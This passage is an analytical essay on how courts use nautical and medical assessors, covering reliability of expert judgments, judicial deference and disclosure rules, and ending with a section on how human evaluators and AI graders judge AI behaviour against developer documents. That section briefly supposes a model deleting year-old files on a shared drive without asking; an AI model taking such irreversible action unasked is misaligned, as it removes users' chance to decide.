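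Hayward and Hofer's figure of 0.34 was for an average of two reviewers, so by the same formula a single reviewer's reliability was only about 0.20. In Hofer and colleagues' study, averaging the pre-discussion ratings of two doctors from different pairs would raise reliability from 0.14 to about 0.25, more than discussion did.

Twelve assessors at the current fee would cost £11,280 for each full day in court. No court is likely to pay that, but written answers from three would cost much less and bring most of the early gain from averaging. Averaging also suits some questions better than others. A judge can average three answers about how many degrees a ship should have turned. But if one assessor says port and two say starboard, the average would be slightly to starboard, which could be the worst choice, so the judge has to examine their reasons.

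Averaging more ratings does not reduce an error that all the raters make. Suppose that every rater on a panel scores care one point lower on a ten-point scale when the patient has died, and that each also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of two points. Averaging twelve ratings reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.6 of a point, but the one-point penalty for the death remains.

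A shared bias can make a panel look more reliable. Suppose the real quality of the care contributes 1 unit of variance to each rater's scores, a shared reaction to the outcome contributes another, and the rater's own errors contribute 2. The raters' reliability will appear to be 0.50, because the quality of the care and the shared reaction both make their scores rise and fall together, but only a quarter of the variance in each rater's scores comes from the care. As the panel grows, the reliability of its average score approaches 1, but the share of the variance in that average that comes from the reaction to the outcome approaches half.

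The anaesthetists who judged temporary and permanent injuries differently had a bias of this kind. A court that appointed a hundred of them would get a very stable answer that still depended on how badly the patient was hurt. Appointing more experts does help with differences in strictness, such as those Petty and colleagues found among general practitioners who write expert reports, because a strict expert and a lenient one offset each other.

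### From doctors to mariners

Nautical assessors would probably agree more than the doctors did, because ships' positions are measurable and Dorey started from agreed facts. Psychiatrists often have to settle the facts for themselves. Palo Alto University summarises a study in which independent evaluators all agreed on both whether a defendant had a psychotic disorder and whether the defendant had a substance-related disorder in only 46.5% of cases. In the rest, they disagreed before they reached the legal question.

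Mariners also train on one set of international rules, and some of those rules, such as the one on steady compass bearings, give firm answers. Applying them is more like Hawaii's question about fitness to stand trial, on which evaluators agreed fairly well. Judging "good seamanship" is more like Hawaii's question about release, because the standard defines what to judge but not which factors to weigh or how heavily. Two Elder Brethren could rank speed, early action and sea room quite differently.

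Agreement also depends on how broad the answer is. Acklin and Velasquez cite a study of 100 patients in which clinicians using a checklist had a kappa of 0.60 for schizophrenia alone. Their kappa rose to 0.98 when the researchers counted any disorder in the same broad group as a match. Assessors would probably also agree more on whether the Eleftheria was going too fast than on an exact speed.

However, the collision cases that reach trial are likely to be the ones on which competent people can disagree, because the owners of a ship that was obviously to blame have every reason to settle. The medical studies usually included easy cases as well as hard ones, which tends to raise kappa. Assessors might therefore agree less than doctors even if they were equally skilled.

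The medical and psychiatric figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often assessors would agree. But the experts in all of these fields were qualified, and in most of the fields a second expert would often have given a different answer. It is therefore unreasonable to assume, without evidence, that one assessor's answer to a question of degree represents the profession's view.

Measuring how often assessors agree would not be difficult. A researcher could take the agreed facts and track data from 30 old collision cases, remove the ships' names and the last few minutes of each encounter, and send them to six mariners who had not followed the trials. Each mariner would answer the original judge's questions alone and in writing. Adding some close encounters that ended safely would show whether the mariners agree more about ordinary watchkeeping than about the disputed cases that reach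 a judge.

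## Who decides, the expert or the judge

In English law the assessor advises and the judge decides, a rule supported by cases such as *The Ansonia* (1920) and *The Australia* (1927). A judge who doubts that one assessor represents the view of the whole profession can therefore reject the advice. Teare (2022), re-deciding a case about the container ship Ever Smart, cited *The Australia* to show that an appeal court's assessors have no more authority than those at the trial.

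A judge can be free to reject advice and hardly ever do so, which leaves open how much influence assessors have in practice.

### One rejection in 30 answers

Four recent Admiralty trials give some idea. Two are the Ever Smart and Kiveli cases. The others are *FMG Hong Kong Shipping Limited v The Owners of the MSC Apollo* (Teare, 2023), about a collision off the Chinese port of Tianjin, and *Denver Maritime Limited v Belpareil AS* (Baker, 2024), about one off Bangladesh. The table groups the assessors' answers by topic, except in the Kiveli case, where it counts the numbered questions.

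| Case | Accepted | Adjusted or accepted in part | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever Smart (2022), 5 answers | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| MSC Apollo (2023), 3 answers on passing distance, giving way and speed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Belpareil (2024), 5 answers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Kiveli (2025), 17 answers | Most | Several | 0 |

All three adjustments in the Ever Smart case concerned timing. The assessors said the other ship, a tanker called the Alexandra 1, should have turned away no later than 15 minutes before the collision, so that the ships would pass at least three cables (about 560 metres) apart. The tanker's owners then produced new computer plots, which the assessors had not seen. In one of them, turning 15 minutes before the collision left a gap of 4.8 cables. Teare therefore moved the limit to about 13 minutes.

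The one outright rejection came in the Belpareil case. On the night of 8 November 2021, the Belpareil dragged its anchor towards another bulk carrier, the Kiran Australia, and engine trouble stopped it from holding its position. The two ships then spent about 40 minutes avoiding each other. Three minutes before they collided, the Kiran Australia was 115 metres ahead. Its master reduced engine power to take the strain off his anchor chain while the crew hauled it in, and the ship fell back. The Belpareil's master kept his engine at full ahead. Neither master would change what he was doing, although each could see the other's actions.

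The assessors first said that a competent mariner in the Kiran Australia's position would have tried to raise the anchor without dropping back. When the judge asked them to clarify, they said its master had in fact acted competently. Baker did not accept that. The assessors had excused the master partly because he had a large ship in a strong tide, but the Belpareil was the same size, sat deeper and had an unreliable engine. They thought the anchor was nearly up, but five lengths of chain were still in the water and the crew had taken about 11 minutes to bring in three. They also suggested that the Belpareil's own chain had drawn it towards the other ship, but there was no evidence of this.

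By the end of the trial, the Belpareil's owners were alleging no other fault by the Kiran Australia, so the Belpareil would have borne all the liability if the judge had accepted the answer. He rejected it and divided the liability 70% to 30%.

One judge read distances off a plot, and the other noticed that the assessors had treated two similar ships differently and had some of the facts wrong. Neither judge needed to know more about seamanship than the assessors to do this. A judge would find it much harder to catch an answer that was consistent and fitted the record but misdescribed what competent mariners do.

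The sample is small, with only four trials and three judges, and Commodore William Walworth was an assessor in three of the trials. The totals would also change if the answers were divided differently. The figures suggest that outright rejection is unusual, but they can't give a reliable rate.

### Agreement or deference?

A judge who accepts nearly all of the assessors' answers may be deferring to them or may simply agree with them. In the Apollo case, the assessors said that the ships should have passed at least half a nautical mile apart, and the barrister for the Apollo called this a counsel of perfection. Teare accepted the figure because it was about what he would have expected himself and because nobody had given him a "cogent reason" to reject it. The first reason is agreement, while the second is mild deference, because it leaves the party who dislikes the advice to show what is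 wrong with it.

Judges who hear many collision cases can test an assessor's answer against some knowledge of their own. In the Belpareil case, Baker found one serious fault without asking the assessors. He thought it obvious that a ship with a dragging anchor and a failing engine should have warned the ships around it.

Most judges who appoint an expert do so because they lack the knowledge to answer a question, which also makes it hard for them to check the expert's answer. *Bolitho* lets a judge reject a professional opinion that does not stand up to logic, but a judge cannot tell by logic alone whether three cables is too far or not far enough. A judge who gets a single answer also misses the warning that Hawaii's judges got from a split panel.

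In a 1993 study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the US federal courts, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging reported that when a court appointed an expert, the outcome was almost always consistent with the expert's advice. The parties' right to cross-examine these experts does not seem to stop a neutral opinion from prevailing. But this finding has the same limitation as the Admiralty count, because the experts may have been right, and some judges would have reached the same result without them.

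To tell whether a judge deferred to an expert, we need to know what the judge would have decided without the expert. Courts rarely reveal this, but one did in 1942, almost by accident.

### Advisable to have, unreasonable to refuse

Simeon Richardson, a steel erector, suffered a rupture at work in 1937. An operation that year did not cure him, and his employers agreed to pay him weekly compensation. In 1941 his employers applied for a review of the payments, arguing that he was still unable to work only because he had unreasonably refused a second operation. A county court judge, Sir Gerald Hurst, heard the case as arbitrator, with Dr Brend, a specialist in nervous diseases, as his medical assessor.

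Three doctors called by the employers said a second operation was advisable and should succeed. Two specialists called by Richardson were firmly against it. They said that the first operation had left him with a neurosis, and that another would probably make it worse.

Richardson's barrister had begun his closing speech when Hurst stopped him and called on the other side, which usually means that a judge does not need to hear more in favour of the side he has stopped. Then Brend asked to examine Richardson, did so in private and advised in favour of the operation. Hurst adopted his view, held that the refusal was unreasonable and suspended the payments.

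The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided the case in December 1943. Simon (1944), in *Richardson v Redpath Brown & Co Ltd*, noted that the arbitrator had apparently been ready to decide for the workman until the assessor examined him. The assessor's opinion, which neither side could question, had outweighed the evidence of two specialists who had both seen the workman soon after his first operation.

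The Lords found two errors, one of which was the examination itself. An assessor can explain technical evidence, suggest questions for the witnesses and advise on what follows from facts that others have proved. But Brend had supplied new evidence, and the arbitrator had treated him as what Simon called "an unsworn witness in the special confidence of the arbitrator". Lord Russell, another of the judges, pointed out that the arbitrator had relied on the effect of wartime bombing on Richardson's nerves. Bombing did not appear in the arbitrator's notes of the evidence, so Russell inferred that this had come from the assessor.

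The other error would have remained even if Brend had never left the courtroom. He had advised that Richardson should have the operation, but the legal question was whether Richardson was unreasonable to refuse it. Brend could have been completely right about the medicine without answering that question, because a patient can reasonably refuse an operation that would have helped him. Two specialists had told Richardson that the operation would harm him, and Simon quoted his own remark from an earlier case that a man's decision depends much more on his doctor's conclusion than on the logic behind it.

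The medical question is easy to confuse with the question of whether the refusal was reasonable, and the Court of Appeal confused them. Lord Justice MacKinnon correctly said that the question of reasonableness was "not a medical one" and was for the judge alone, but he then decided it by considering whether the specialists' medical objection was sound.

A better question for the assessor would have been whether a competent doctor could have advised this patient against the operation. If Brend had said yes, the employers' case would have been very weak. If he had said no, the arbitrator would still have had to decide whether an ordinary workman could be expected to know that his specialists were wrong. The Lords did not send the case back for a new hearing. The employers had to prove that the refusal was unreasonable, and there was not enough evidence for that finding, so Richardson kept his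 payments.

### When the rule changes, so does the advice

An expert's answer replaced the legal question in Richardson's case, whereas in the Ever Smart case the expert advice changed when the courts changed the legal question.

The Ever Smart was leaving Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, on the night of 11 February 2015. The Alexandra 1, a laden tanker, was waiting just outside the dredged channel for the pilot who was guiding the Ever Smart out. The tanker was moving across the approach to the channel at only one or two knots. The Ever Smart had drifted to the wrong side of the channel. After the pilot left, its master stopped keeping a look-out and increased speed, and the ship hit the tanker at 12.4 knots.

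At the first trial, in 2017, the judge held that the crossing rule did not apply because a ship waiting for a pilot was not on a settled course. The tanker Alexandra 1 therefore had only a general duty of good seamanship. He put 80% of the liability on the Ever Smart and 20% on the Alexandra 1, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2018. In 2021 the Supreme Court held instead that two ships are crossing if they approach each other on a steady bearing, even if the one that must give way is on an erratic course. The Alexandra 1 had the Ever Smart on its starboard side, so it should have kept out of the way.

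Both the trial judge and the Supreme Court sat with nautical assessors, but the disagreement was over what the rule meant, which experience at sea could not settle. The Supreme Court sent the division of liability back to the trial judge, who heard the arguments again in November 2021 with two assessors.

At the first trial, the assessors said that good seamanship did not require the tanker to keep a minimum distance from the first pair of channel buoys. At the second, new assessors said that the tanker should not have gone closer to the channel entrance while the Ever Smart was coming out. The tanker's owners relied on the earlier advice. Teare accepted that there was some tension between the two answers and that neither pair of assessors had more authority than the other. He thought the first answer might have been sound, but he preferred the later advice because only the second pair had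 been asked what the crossing rule required, which was now the question.

The new division was 70% to the Ever Smart and 30% to the Alexandra 1.

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever Smart's share | 80% | 70% |
| Alexandra 1's share | 20% | 30% |
| Net payment to the Alexandra 1's owners | About $6.94 million | About $5.76 million |

The last row uses the losses the court had already assessed, $9.31 million for the tanker and $2.53 million for the container ship, excluding interest and costs. Under the first division, the tanker's owners could recover 80% of their loss and owed 20% of the other side's. The change in the legal rule cost them about $1.18 million.

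The judge didn't ask the assessors to divide the blame. He reasoned that keeping the old shares would ignore the tanker's breach of the crossing rule. He considered putting 75% of the blame on the Ever Smart and 25% on the tanker, and admitted that his mind had "wavered". The tanker had contributed more to the collision itself. But the Ever Smart's speed had caused far more of the damage, and its lack of a look-out was a much worse fault.

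The tanker's owners also argued that their master's mistake was easier to excuse because a judge and a unanimous Court of Appeal had made it too. Teare thought it would be unprincipled to reduce the blame for that reason. The fairness objection about a figure that nobody had at the time applies again here, and is in one way harder to answer, because the master had to follow a rule that four experienced judges later misread. Teare did make an allowance for the master's situation, because the port authorities had told the master to be at the buoys before the pilot was free.

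### Keeping assessors out of questions of law

The Kiveli appeal raised a procedural version of the same problem. Nobody had arranged assessors for the hearing in February 2026, because neither side had asked for them and the judges saw no need. On the first morning, the Kiveli's owners objected that the court's own practice direction made assessors the default. The court adjourned for eight days while staff and Trinity House found the two mariners who served as assessors, but it then asked them no questions.

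Lord Justice Coulson confirmed that the draft questions about the meaning of the rules were for the court to answer, as both sides had conceded. The owners had also drafted questions on the division of blame, but these would have mattered only if the owners had won on the law. The Court of Appeal therefore did not have to decide whether such questions can properly be put to a mariner.

Coulson proposed that the judge who gives permission to appeal should also decide whether the appeal needs assessors and, if so, for what. If the order didn't mention assessors, that would mean the court didn't want them. He thought it wrong to require them "regardless of circumstance", partly because some of the owners' arguments had seemed like an attempt to rerun the trial. A second pair of experts would give a losing party an obvious opportunity to do that.

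Under the proposal, expert help has to relate to an identified question. But the line between law and seamanship is less clear than the owners' concession suggests. In the Apollo case, Teare had also treated the meaning of the rules as a matter for the judge. One side argued that two ships were meeting head-on when just one of them could see both of the other's side lights. Teare rejected this by reading the rule as a whole, without asking the assessors. Yet the assessors largely decided, without being asked, whether the crossing rule applied in that case.

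The crossing rule applies only if there is a risk of collision. The judge asked the assessors what the minimum safe passing distance would have been, and they said half a nautical mile if the Apollo was to pass behind the other ship. Twelve minutes before the collision, the ships were on course to pass about 0.4 miles apart, so there was a risk of collision and the crossing rule applied. The judge drew that legal conclusion, but he had little left to decide once he had accepted the assessors' figure.

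### How the question divides the work

The wording of a question determines how much of the decision passes to the assessor. These examples run from the least to the most.

| What the judge asks | Example | What remains for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| What could a competent officer have seen or understood? | When could the tanker's crew have realised that the bearing was steady? | What the rules then required, and whether there was fault |
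| What should the officer have done? | What was the latest time for the Apollo to take early and substantial action? | Whether the failure was a fault, and how serious it was |
| Was the officer's conduct acceptable? | Was it unsafe to increase to full ahead? | Little except the division of blame |

Commodore Dorey's advice that a competent officer would have seen the other ship as "ahead or nearly ahead" answered a question of the first kind. A mariner is well qualified to answer it, and a judge can compare the answer with the recorded bearings. The question of whether the conduct was negligent combines what the officer could see, what competent officers do and how much care the law demands. If the assessor answered only yes or no, the judge could not tell which of these the assessor had relied on.

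Courts rarely use the word "negligent" in a question to an assessor, but their questions can come close to it. Baker (2022), in *MV Pacific Pearl Co Limited v NYK Orpheus Corp & Anor*, a case about a collision in the Suez Canal, defined good seamanship as the "skill, care and nerve" ordinarily found in competent mariners. Under this definition, bad seamanship is a decision that no ordinarily competent mariner acting with care would have made, so an assessor who calls a manoeuvre bad seamanship has more or less found the officer negligent. Baker also treats good seamanship as a question of fact, which helps explain why courts ask mariners about it and usually accept their answers.

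In the Belpareil case, the assessors gave the judge, Baker, two kinds of answer about the same manoeuvre. They first said that a competent mariner would have tried to raise the anchor without dropping back. Baker then asked whether a competent master might reasonably have done what this master did, and they said that he had acted competently. Baker accepted the first answer and rejected the second. This is only one example, but it shows an advantage of also asking the narrower question. If Baker had asked only for the overall judgment, he would have had no expert advice to support his own conclusion.

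A small change in how the judge words a question can also change the standard the assessors apply. In the Ever Smart case, the judge first asked when the tanker "ought" to have acted, and the assessors said 18 minutes before the collision. When he asked for the latest acceptable time, they said 15 minutes. They explained that they had first considered a range of times but chose the best one because the question asked for a single time. If the judge had relied on their first answer, he would have measured the master against the ideal time to turn, not the last acceptable one.

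When Teare questioned the assessors in the Apollo case a year later, he asked from the start for the latest time by which the Apollo should have acted. They said seven minutes before the collision, although the duty to give way had arisen 12 minutes before it. The other side wanted him to hold that the Apollo should have acted sooner, but he refused because the rule requires early, not immediate, action.

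A judge can also state a view and ask the assessors whether they agree, as Steel did when he put it to the Elder Brethren that the Eleftheria and the Hakki Deval should have slowed down at 2 miles. This is a reasonable check for something that only a mariner would notice. But the judge learns less from agreement than from an independent answer. If Steel had asked an open question, the assessors might have said 3 miles, even if they thought 2 miles close enough to accept. Assessors may also hesitate to contradict the judge on a point that seems minor. A judge who wants both an independent answer and a check can ask the open question first, get the reply in writing, and only then put forward a view.

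## Disclosure, reply and the independence of the expert

From 1867 until 2004, the parties to an English collision trial usually had no chance to comment on the assessors' advice before the judge relied on it. Earlier judges summed up the evidence in open court and then took the assessors' opinion. Sir Robert Phillimore ended that practice in *The Hannibal* (1867), when he announced that he and the Trinity Masters would retire together and return with the judgment. Some later judges described some or all of the advice in their judgments, but once judgment was given, a party could correct a mistake only by appealing.

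Judges also refused to hear the parties' own experts on navigation and seamanship, because the assessors were there to advise on those subjects. The judges occasionally made exceptions, for example when a witness knew more about a subject than the assessors did.

### The case for private advice

Chief Justice Thurlow defended the practice in *The Telendos* (1982), a Canadian decision that the Federal Court of Appeal quoted at length in 1996. He argued that assessors spared the court from long, conflicting and often unpersuasive opinion evidence, and that the judge could ask them for more help at any time before giving judgment. Thurlow thought that letting the parties call experts as well would combine the faults of both systems. The judge would hear the parties' experts cross-examined in public and the assessors' advice in private, and might then have to choose between them.

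Thurlow acknowledged that the parties might never learn what the assessors had said and could not challenge it, so the judge had to rely on an untested opinion. He proposed that courts choose between assessors and expert witnesses at the start of each case. American courts did not have this choice, because the US Supreme Court had rejected the use of nautical assessors in 1855.

Private advice is cheap and comes from someone neither side has hired, but that person can still make mistakes. Under the practice begun in 1867, the judges in the Kiveli and Ever Smart cases would have given judgment without the parties' corrections to a course figure and a deadline.

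### Porto Seguro: three experts refused

On the evening of 11 December 1984, the cargo ship Beograd left a lock on the St Lawrence Seaway. Its pilot thought anchored ships were blocking part of the channel, so he cut through the anchorage, intending to pass south of another cargo ship, the Federal Danube. The current pushed the Beograd sideways, and the bow of the Federal Danube struck it near the stern.

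Porto Seguro, which insured the beans, paid out about $4.4 million and sued the Federal Danube's owners. The trial judge blamed the Beograd alone. On appeal, Porto Seguro argued that the Federal Danube was 25% to 30% responsible, a share worth roughly $1.1 million to $1.3 million.

The defendants had asked for assessors well before the trial, and the court appointed a ship's captain and a naval architect. Porto Seguro had expert reports from a captain on navigation, an engineer on currents and the ships' speeds, and a specialist on the angle of impact. The judge refused to hear these experts, and did not tell the parties what she had asked the assessors or what they had replied. So the defendants' request for neutral advice had also, intentionally or not, kept out Porto Seguro's experts.

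The Federal Danube's captain testified at trial that he had run the engines at half speed astern because full speed would have been less effective from a standstill. The trial judge noted that Porto Seguro had presented no evidence to contradict him. Justice MacGuigan, who dissented in the Federal Court of Appeal, pointed out that the rule against expert evidence had prevented Porto Seguro from doing so.

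Justice Pratte, in the majority, saw no unfairness. He argued that courts may exclude evidence that serves no purpose, and that specialist tribunals do not have to disclose the advice they get from their own specialists. But he still thought the judge had gone too far. The traditional rule covered only seamanship, so appointing a naval architect did not justify excluding the engineer's evidence. Pratte read the engineer's written evidence and decided it would have made no difference, because Porto Seguro's lawyers could have put the same points in argument. That reasoning is not very convincing, since a judge has good reason to give a calculation about river currents more weight when an engineer has sworn to it and answered questions about it.

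In *Porto Seguro v. Belcan S.A.* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed the decision and ordered a new trial. Justice McLachlin held that parties have a right to present evidence on every important point, and that the old rule excluded a whole category of evidence. She also rejected the assumption that assessors would be expert in every matter, because ships now carried complex computerised equipment, often designed for a particular vessel, that an able captain might never have used. The parties could not reply to the assessors' advice because it was kept secret. Excluding other experts could also give the impression that the assessors were deciding the facts.

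Canadian courts could still use assessors, but McLachlin set conditions:

- Assessors may help the judge understand technical evidence.
- They may advise on disputed facts only if the court discloses the advice and gives the parties a sufficient right to respond.
- In every case, the parties may call their own experts, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. These allow each side five without the court's permission.

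She called these general guidelines, which a judge could vary after consulting the parties, provided the trial stayed fair.

The conditions depend on distinguishing an explanation from an opinion. MacGuigan gave the example of a patent case about obscure chemistry, in which the judge constantly needs help just to follow the evidence. He saw no need to disclose that help, but warned judges not to ask for opinions in the guise of information. In a collision case, a judge could privately ask how to read a radar plot. But if the judge asks whether a competent officer would have been alarmed by that plot, the parties should see the answer. When the conversation is private, only the judge and the assessor know when it has moved from explanation to opinion. Dr Brend went well beyond explanation when he examined Simeon Richardson in private.

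The timing of disclosure matters too. In *The Sun Diamond* (1975), Justice Collier proposed that the lawyers help draft the questions before their closing arguments, but he planned to reveal the answers only in his judgment. The lawyers could have argued about what the assessors should say, but they would have had no chance to respond to the answers. MacGuigan wanted the answers disclosed before the hearing ended. The trial didn't test Collier's procedure, because neither he nor the lawyers proposed any questions.

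### The Bow Spring: a right to comment

The English Court of Appeal required disclosure seven years after the Canadian decision. The Bow Spring, a chemical tanker, had run aground in the Suez Canal. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *The "Bow Spring" and the "Manzanillo II"* (2005), the tanker's owners said it was grounded deliberately to avoid a dredger that seemed about to enter the channel.

In an addendum to its 2004 judgment, the court held that the practice begun in The Hannibal did not meet the fair hearing requirements of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A judge had to show the parties' lawyers the assessors' advice and let them comment on it. The court noted that the lawyers in this case might have cleared up a point central to the dispute if they had seen the advice.

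Mr Justice Gross turned this ruling into the procedure that Bryan later followed in the Kiveli case. The Academy of Experts' *Guidelines for Assessors* praises the procedure for discouraging judges from privately asking assessors whatever occurs to them. But it still allows some private advice. According to Steamship Mutual's *Collision Court Consultation With Nautical Assessors* (2005), a judge who goes back to the assessors after hearing the parties' comments only has to record the new exchange in the judgment, not disclose it beforehand.

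Gross wanted to avoid the cost and delay of "ping pong" between the parties after the hearing. That is reasonable for a minor clarification, but a request for clarification can produce a decisive answer. In the Belpareil case, such a request produced the one answer the judge rejected outright. When a second answer changes or extends the first, the parties should be able to comment on it too.

Replies do take time. In the Kiveli case, the last submissions arrived about six weeks after Dorey's answers. But Dorey had taken nine weeks to answer, so a court could also save time by setting the assessor an earlier deadline.

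England did not adopt the other half of *Porto Seguro*, the right to call experts. It did not completely abandon its rule against party experts under the Civil Evidence Act 1972, although the Supreme Court of Canada said it had. Steel still excluded the parties' expert reports in the Eleftheria case in 2006.

An English party can therefore reply to the assessor, but usually only through a barrister. A barrister can point out a wrong course figure, which anyone can check, but is less able to challenge a professional judgment. Another mariner would be the obvious person to supply the "cogent reason" Teare wanted before rejecting the half-mile figure in the Apollo case. A court could allow each side a short written comment from its own expert, limited to the assessor's answers, which would cost much less than having both experts testify.

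### Scotland's earlier safeguards

Scotland had some of these safeguards more than a century before The Bow Spring. The *Nautical Assessors (Scotland) Act, 1894* gave any party to a maritime case the right to have an assessor summoned. A party could object to the proposed assessor or to the assessor's qualifications, and the judge had to make a note of the questions put to the assessor and the answers. But the Act gave the parties no right to see the note before judgment or to respond to it.

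New court rules replaced most of the *Nautical Assessors (Scotland) Act 1894* in 1994. Scottish Courts' *Assessors*, which sets out the current rules for Scotland's highest civil court, keeps the note and requires the judge to place it in the case file. Until 2025, the rules also barred parties from calling experts on nautical matters when a nautical assessor was helping the court. The Scottish Civil Justice Council's *Act of Sederunt (Rules of the Court of Session 1994 Amendment)* (2025) removed that bar.

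| System | Can the parties reply to the advice before judgment? | Can they call experts on the same subject? |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1867 to 2004 | Usually not | Rarely |
| Canada, since 1997 | Yes, if it concerns disputed facts | Yes, within the ordinary limits |
| England, since 2004 | Yes, except for later clarifications | Only with the court's permission |
| Scotland, since 2025 | The rules require a note but do not mention a reply | One for each side, or more with permission |

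Scotland's limit of one expert per side largely resolves Thurlow's worry about duplicated evidence. A judge can compare the assessor's view with two others without hearing many witnesses. Combining this limit with the English right to comment on the assessor's advice would protect the parties better than either country does now.

### Who chooses the assessor

Disclosure lets a party respond to advice, but it doesn't show whether the person who gave it was independent. In England the court proposes an assessor and the parties may only object. In Scotland the parties choose the assessor by agreement, and the court chooses only if they can't agree. The 2025 change also ended the requirement to keep a list of nautical assessors. Trinity House had recommended everyone on the list approved in 2009, so the change may make it easier to choose someone from elsewhere.

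Porto Seguro also complained that its assessors were biased. In the previous ten years, both had worked as consultants or expert witnesses for the law firm that represented the defendants. More than 15 years earlier, the naval architect had also worked for one of the defendant companies. The Federal Court of Appeal held that these facts did not justify a reasonable fear of bias. MacGuigan, who accepted Porto Seguro's other complaints, agreed with the majority on this one. He noted that the assessor he was considering had worked for both sides' lawyers, and that the evidence did not show what kind of work he had done for the company. The Supreme Court ordered the new trial on other grounds and did not rule on bias.

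In a small profession, banning everyone who has worked for a party or its lawyers might leave no qualified assessors. But MacGuigan's approach required Porto Seguro to prove what someone else had done for its opponent many years earlier. It would be fairer to make proposed assessors list their past paid work for the parties and their lawyers before the court appoints them. The English rule on notifying the parties of a proposed assessor does not mention past clients.

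An assessor with no link to either side may still share the habits of a small professional circle. Lloyd's Law Reports' *The "Bow Spring" v. "Manzanillo II"* (2004) names Captain Ian Gibb as one of the two Elder Brethren who sat with Steel at the trial. Gibb sat with Steel again in the Eleftheria case. Commodore Walworth was an assessor in three of the four recent trials discussed earlier.

Experienced assessors probably give clearer answers because they know what a judge needs. But a judge who hears from the same few mariners for years may adopt their view of good seamanship. Some of what Teare expected in the Apollo case, for example, may have come from earlier assessors. If so, his agreement with the half-mile figure was a weaker check on the advice than it appeared.

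MacGuigan traced the ban on party experts to the unusual trust English courts placed in Trinity House, and he saw no equivalent body in Canada. Justice Chevalier, in the majority, replied that courts could presume from an assessor's appointment that he was as qualified and independent as one from Trinity House. But presuming this can't reveal blind spots an assessor shares with his colleagues, and neither can adding a second assessor from the same circle. England's practice of pairing assessors from two bodies on appeals only partly addresses this problem, because both bodies recruit from the same profession. A pilot or a serving officer might add more variety.

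### Experts who know who hired them

Courts accept these risks partly because party experts pose more obvious ones. A party can look for a favourable expert before the trial. Suppose only 20% of competent mariners would say an officer acted properly. If the officer's lawyers consult five competent mariners independently, they have a 67% chance of finding at least one who supports him (1 − 0.8⁵). That expert may be honest, but the judge will not hear from the others.

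The side that hires an expert can also influence the expert's opinion. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard scales used to assess risk. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence.

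The researchers had decided which side each expert appeared to work for, so the difference could not have come from lawyers seeking out favourable experts. It was larger on a psychopathy checklist that requires a lot of judgment than on a scale based mainly on the offender's record. If mariners acting as experts showed a similar pattern, it would affect their opinions about good seamanship more than their calculations of speed. But the experiment does not show how mariners would respond, and not every expert in it favoured the side that seemed to be paying.

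In *Blind Expertise* (2010), the legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed a way to make experts more independent of the parties. A party would ask an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary would choose a qualified expert and pay for the review without revealing which side had asked. The party could then decide whether to use the opinion in court.

In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a video of a medical negligence trial with an expert on each side. When neither expert was blind to the client, 46% of the jurors found negligence. A blind expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called him. If that side was the patient suing the doctor, doubling the odds would raise the 46% to about 63%.

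Parties therefore have a reason to use blind experts voluntarily. But the experiment measured how persuasive blind experts were, not how accurate. Blinding also doesn't stop a party from asking five experts and using only the one who agrees with it, so the judge or jury would need to know how many opinions the party had obtained.

### What neutral appointment leaves

When a court appoints an assessor, neither party can search for a favourable one, and the assessor has no client to please. But other sources of error remain. Hawaii's court-appointed evaluators often disagreed with each other, and a neutral assessor in a collision case still knows that the ships collided, which can bias their judgment of the crews' earlier decisions.

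An expert's neutrality can make errors harder to catch. A judge expects a party's expert to favour that party, and the other side pays its own expert to look for mistakes. A court's own expert attracts less suspicion and, under the old practice, faced no opposing expert. Cecil and Willging found that outcomes almost always match such an expert's advice, so one mistake can decide a case. The parties have the strongest reason to find the mistake, but they can do so only if the court shows them the advice in time.

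## How people judge AI conduct now, and how well they agree

An evaluator is a person who judges whether an AI system's behaviour was acceptable. Evaluators usually work for a developer or a research group, not a court, and several often judge the same transcript separately. Researchers can therefore calculate how often evaluators agree, which is hardly possible for nautical assessors. In the larger studies, people check only a sample of the behaviour, and other AI models, called AI graders, score the rest.

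### The standard in a behaviour document

A behaviour document is a developer's published statement of how its AI models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Both documents use phrases as open to interpretation as "good seamanship".

| Document | Phrase | What an evaluator has to decide |
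|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | "conscientious employee" | When a request is bad enough for the user that the model should push back |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | "objective point of view" | Which answer to a disputed question counts as neutral |
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | "highly ethical, conscientious, and effective professional" | Which profession to compare with, and how much better than competent the model must be |

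Suppose a user asks a model to free some space on a shared drive, and the model deletes files that nobody has opened for a year. Two evaluators may both read the document correctly and still disagree about whether a conscientious employee would have asked first or just gone ahead.

The phrase in Anthropic's constitution also sets a higher standard than courts use for negligence, close to the "meticulous practitioner" standard that Oliver rejected in *Midland Bank*. A developer can choose to aim that high, but an evaluator who finds that a model fell short hasn't shown that no competent professional would have done the same.

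The documents also change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. An evaluator judging a session from July should use the text that applied in July, for the same reason that the judges in *Roe* set aside later medical knowledge.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the people who rate a model's answers have to use their own discretion where principles conflict or give too little guidance. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by having AI models write more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on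 IT costs.

Three AI graders then received the whole Model Spec and judged 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models. One grader found problems in 48% of the answers, and the other two in about 36%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. At those rates they would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.42.

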